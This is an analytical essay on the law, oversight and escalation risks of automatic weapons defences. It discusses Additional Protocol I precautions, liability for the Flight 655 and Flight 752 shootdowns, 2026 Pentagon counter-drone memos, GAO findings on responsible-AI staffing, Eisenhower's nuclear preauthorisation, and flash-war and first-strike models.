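A treaty on autonomous weapons need not ban ship defences. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. A Phalanx gun switched on for 20 minutes in the open ocean could probably meet those restrictions, but a battery left in automatic mode beneath an airline route would be much less likely to meet them.

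### Precautions before and during an attack

The law of armed conflict already places duties on the people who authorise defensive fire. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an "attack" includes violence in defence as well as offence. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. For operations at sea and in the air, the protocol uses slightly different wording, requiring "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

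Which precautions are feasible depends heavily on when someone could have taken them. A supervisor with two seconds left can do almost nothing, but the officers who wrote the rule may have had two months, which was enough to load airline routes, set a minimum speed and test the rule with the weapons off. Preauthorised defence therefore moves much of the duty to an earlier date, and lack of time during an attack is a poor excuse for omitting a precaution that someone could have taken in harbour. A crew with four minutes and a working radio still has to use them, even if the rule permits fire.

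If a rule for firing leads to a mistaken attack, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do, whether an officer or a machine made the error. But it may pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

Criminal cases against individuals are harder. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and some courts accept recklessness, but an honest mistake is seldom enough. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. That doctrine is hard to apply when a rule authorised in advance fires at the wrong target, because a machine can't commit a crime and its supervisor may not have committed one either. The case would be much stronger against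 a commander who kept using a rule after learning that it fires at airliners, because it would rest on the commander's own knowledge.

Military discipline has a lower threshold for punishment, because armed forces can punish negligence or disobedience. It also covers friendly fire, where the rules protecting civilians don't protect a pilot. Governments use it very differently. The US Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the battery that shot down Flight 752 to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. Many of the victims' families rejected this as a sham that spared senior officials.

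Manufacturers are well protected from lawsuits, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, but in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the shootdown happened in combat. The armed forces are therefore almost the only body that can penalise an engineer's mistake, through contracts and testing.

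### Pressure against delay, and gaps in oversight

Under Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a defence, ExecutiveGov reports. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an approving office doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who asked must alert Hegseth's office.

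Vincent (2026) quotes Hegseth's promise to "take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones" in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. Vincent (2026) later reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, went to senior officials. They were to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction mostly changed which lawyers handle completed legal reviews.

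The memo aims to shorten delays of weeks or months in safety reviews, radio frequency permits and network approvals. It does not order anyone to shoot sooner. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official press release, states that the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and does not permit compromising public safety. Faster approvals can help judgment, because a base that gets its radar in March instead of September may detect a drone earlier and have more time to identify it.

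The memo's weakness is in its incentives. Commanders should count both kinds of mistake, as the firing threshold does. But an official who refuses a request now has to sign an explanation, and none of the published accounts mentions a similar duty for one who approves. A cautious reviewer may approve doubtful requests to avoid the paperwork. The 10-day target for legal reviews adds to this pressure, although the 10 days start only when the lawyers have the information they need. Requiring a short signed statement of the main risk with each approval would be an easy fix.

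Earlier guidance changed who may act against a drone. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, reports that Hegseth signed rules in December 2025 that let base commanders respond to drones beyond the perimeter. This gives commanders more distance and therefore more time, but it also extends their authority over airspace where harmless drones are more likely to fly.

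The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the other side of the balance in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* looked at how the Pentagon applies its principles of responsible AI, and included a survey about ten projects. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI in all. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the most detail on the answers:

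- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said the project's requirements did not match the responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after it entered service.

The six teams that had found risks may be the least worrying, because a team that reports none may not have looked. The three that didn't know about monitoring are a bigger concern, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that could cause unintended engagements. Still, GAO chose the ten cases and some were at an early stage, so the answers can't show how common these problems are. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that most had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles.

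The evidence on staffing is firmer. Only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete. The council where different parts of the department share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of its members had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter. Until it acts on them, the people who check AI projects will remain short-staffed, while those who want faster approval already have a 30-day deadline and a route to the secretary's office.

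### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

Some decisions to fire could commit a whole country, rather than the one ship a captain commits by switching on an automatic gun. Governments faced this problem well before modern AI. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without asking him first. The main weapon was the Genie, an unguided rocket that fighters began to carry in 1957. Its warhead of about 1.5 kilotons could destroy a bomber without a direct hit.

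This use was preauthorised but not automatic, since a pilot still fired the rocket. The decision was also less hurried than one against a sea-skimming missile, because a bomber flying at 250 metres per second needs over half an hour to cover 500 km. Eisenhower's officials worried that an attack might kill the president or cut his communications, so that half an hour would pass without an order.

He limited the authority to the defence of the United States and its approaches, and forces had to follow the existing rules for identifying and engaging hostile aircraft. A separate, broader authorisation in May 1957 covered nuclear weapons for other purposes. Instructions later issued under it let designated senior commanders act only when time and circumstances clearly did not permit a decision by the president. They limited the authority to emergencies and warned against anyone taking it on because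 of an accident or misinformation.

These limits cover place, target and circumstances, as a good firing rule does, and they also name who may act. Such an authorisation also needs fast reporting. If a pilot used a Genie against a single stray bomber, the president would have to learn of it before Moscow reacted or another commander mistook the flash for a Soviet bomb. A fast report can give leaders the chance to withdraw the authority and explain what happened.

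The arrangement reduced the danger that a surprise attack would leave the defenders without orders, but it meant that a misidentified aircraft could have led to a nuclear explosion over American territory. The arrangement stayed secret for decades, so the public could not debate it. The current American requirement for positive direction in homeland missile defence is more cautious, though those interceptors are not nuclear.

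### Could two automatic defences start a war?

Paul Scharre, who wrote Army of None, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automatic systems react to each other before leaders can intervene. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second automatic halt in trading of one important contract helped to stop the fall, but no equivalent authority can impose a pause on two hostile navies.

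Suppose each automatic shot provokes, on average, k automatic shots from the other side. If k is below 1, the exchange dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − k) shots, counting the first, which is 2 shots when k is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If k is above 1, the exchange grows until one side runs out of targets or ammunition, or someone stops it. With k at 1.2 and 20 seconds between rounds, leaders who need 10 minutes to react would not act until 30 rounds had passed, and the thirtieth round alone would involve about 237 shots for each one fired at the start.

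k depends mostly on what the rules permit. If two ships fire automatically only at objects heading towards them, k should be close to zero, because an interceptor that destroys a missile near one ship doesn't threaten the other. k rises if the rules also cover aircraft and drones that patrol close together, and it could pass 1 if they let a system fire back at the radar or launcher behind an attack. Automatic defence that fires only at incoming weapons is therefore far less likely to escalate than automatic retaliation. Angry people could still decide to go to war over a mistaken shot, though this would happen more slowly.

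Supporters of automatic defence reply that weak defences have their own way of starting wars. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that would both prefer peace might attack because each fears that the other is about to. Let A be the cost of a war to the side that strikes first and B the cost of a war to the side that waits and gets hit. If s is the chance that the enemy will attack, striking first looks better when

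s > A/B

Suppose A is 1 and B is 4, because a surprise attack would destroy most of the ships in port. A government would then be tempted to strike if it thought an enemy attack was more than 25% likely. If a reliable defence cuts B to 1.25, the threshold rises to 80%, so the government can wait, ask questions and let a false alarm pass.

The reply is weaker when the same defence also protects the side that strikes first. An aggressor could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on its own defences to stop the few that remained. If this cut A to 0.2 while B stayed at 1.25, the threshold would fall to 16%, lower than with no defence. Fear of this effect was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles.

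A short-range gun on a warship protects the ship against a surprise attack but does little to protect its owner's cities from retaliation if the owner attacks first, so the argument that defences have a calming effect works well for it. A national shield against ballistic missiles could do both, and other governments can't easily tell which effect its owner wants. In either case, the calming effect comes from the defence being reliable. Automatic fire adds to that effect only where people would be too slow, and weakens it if the other side believes the system might shoot by mistake.
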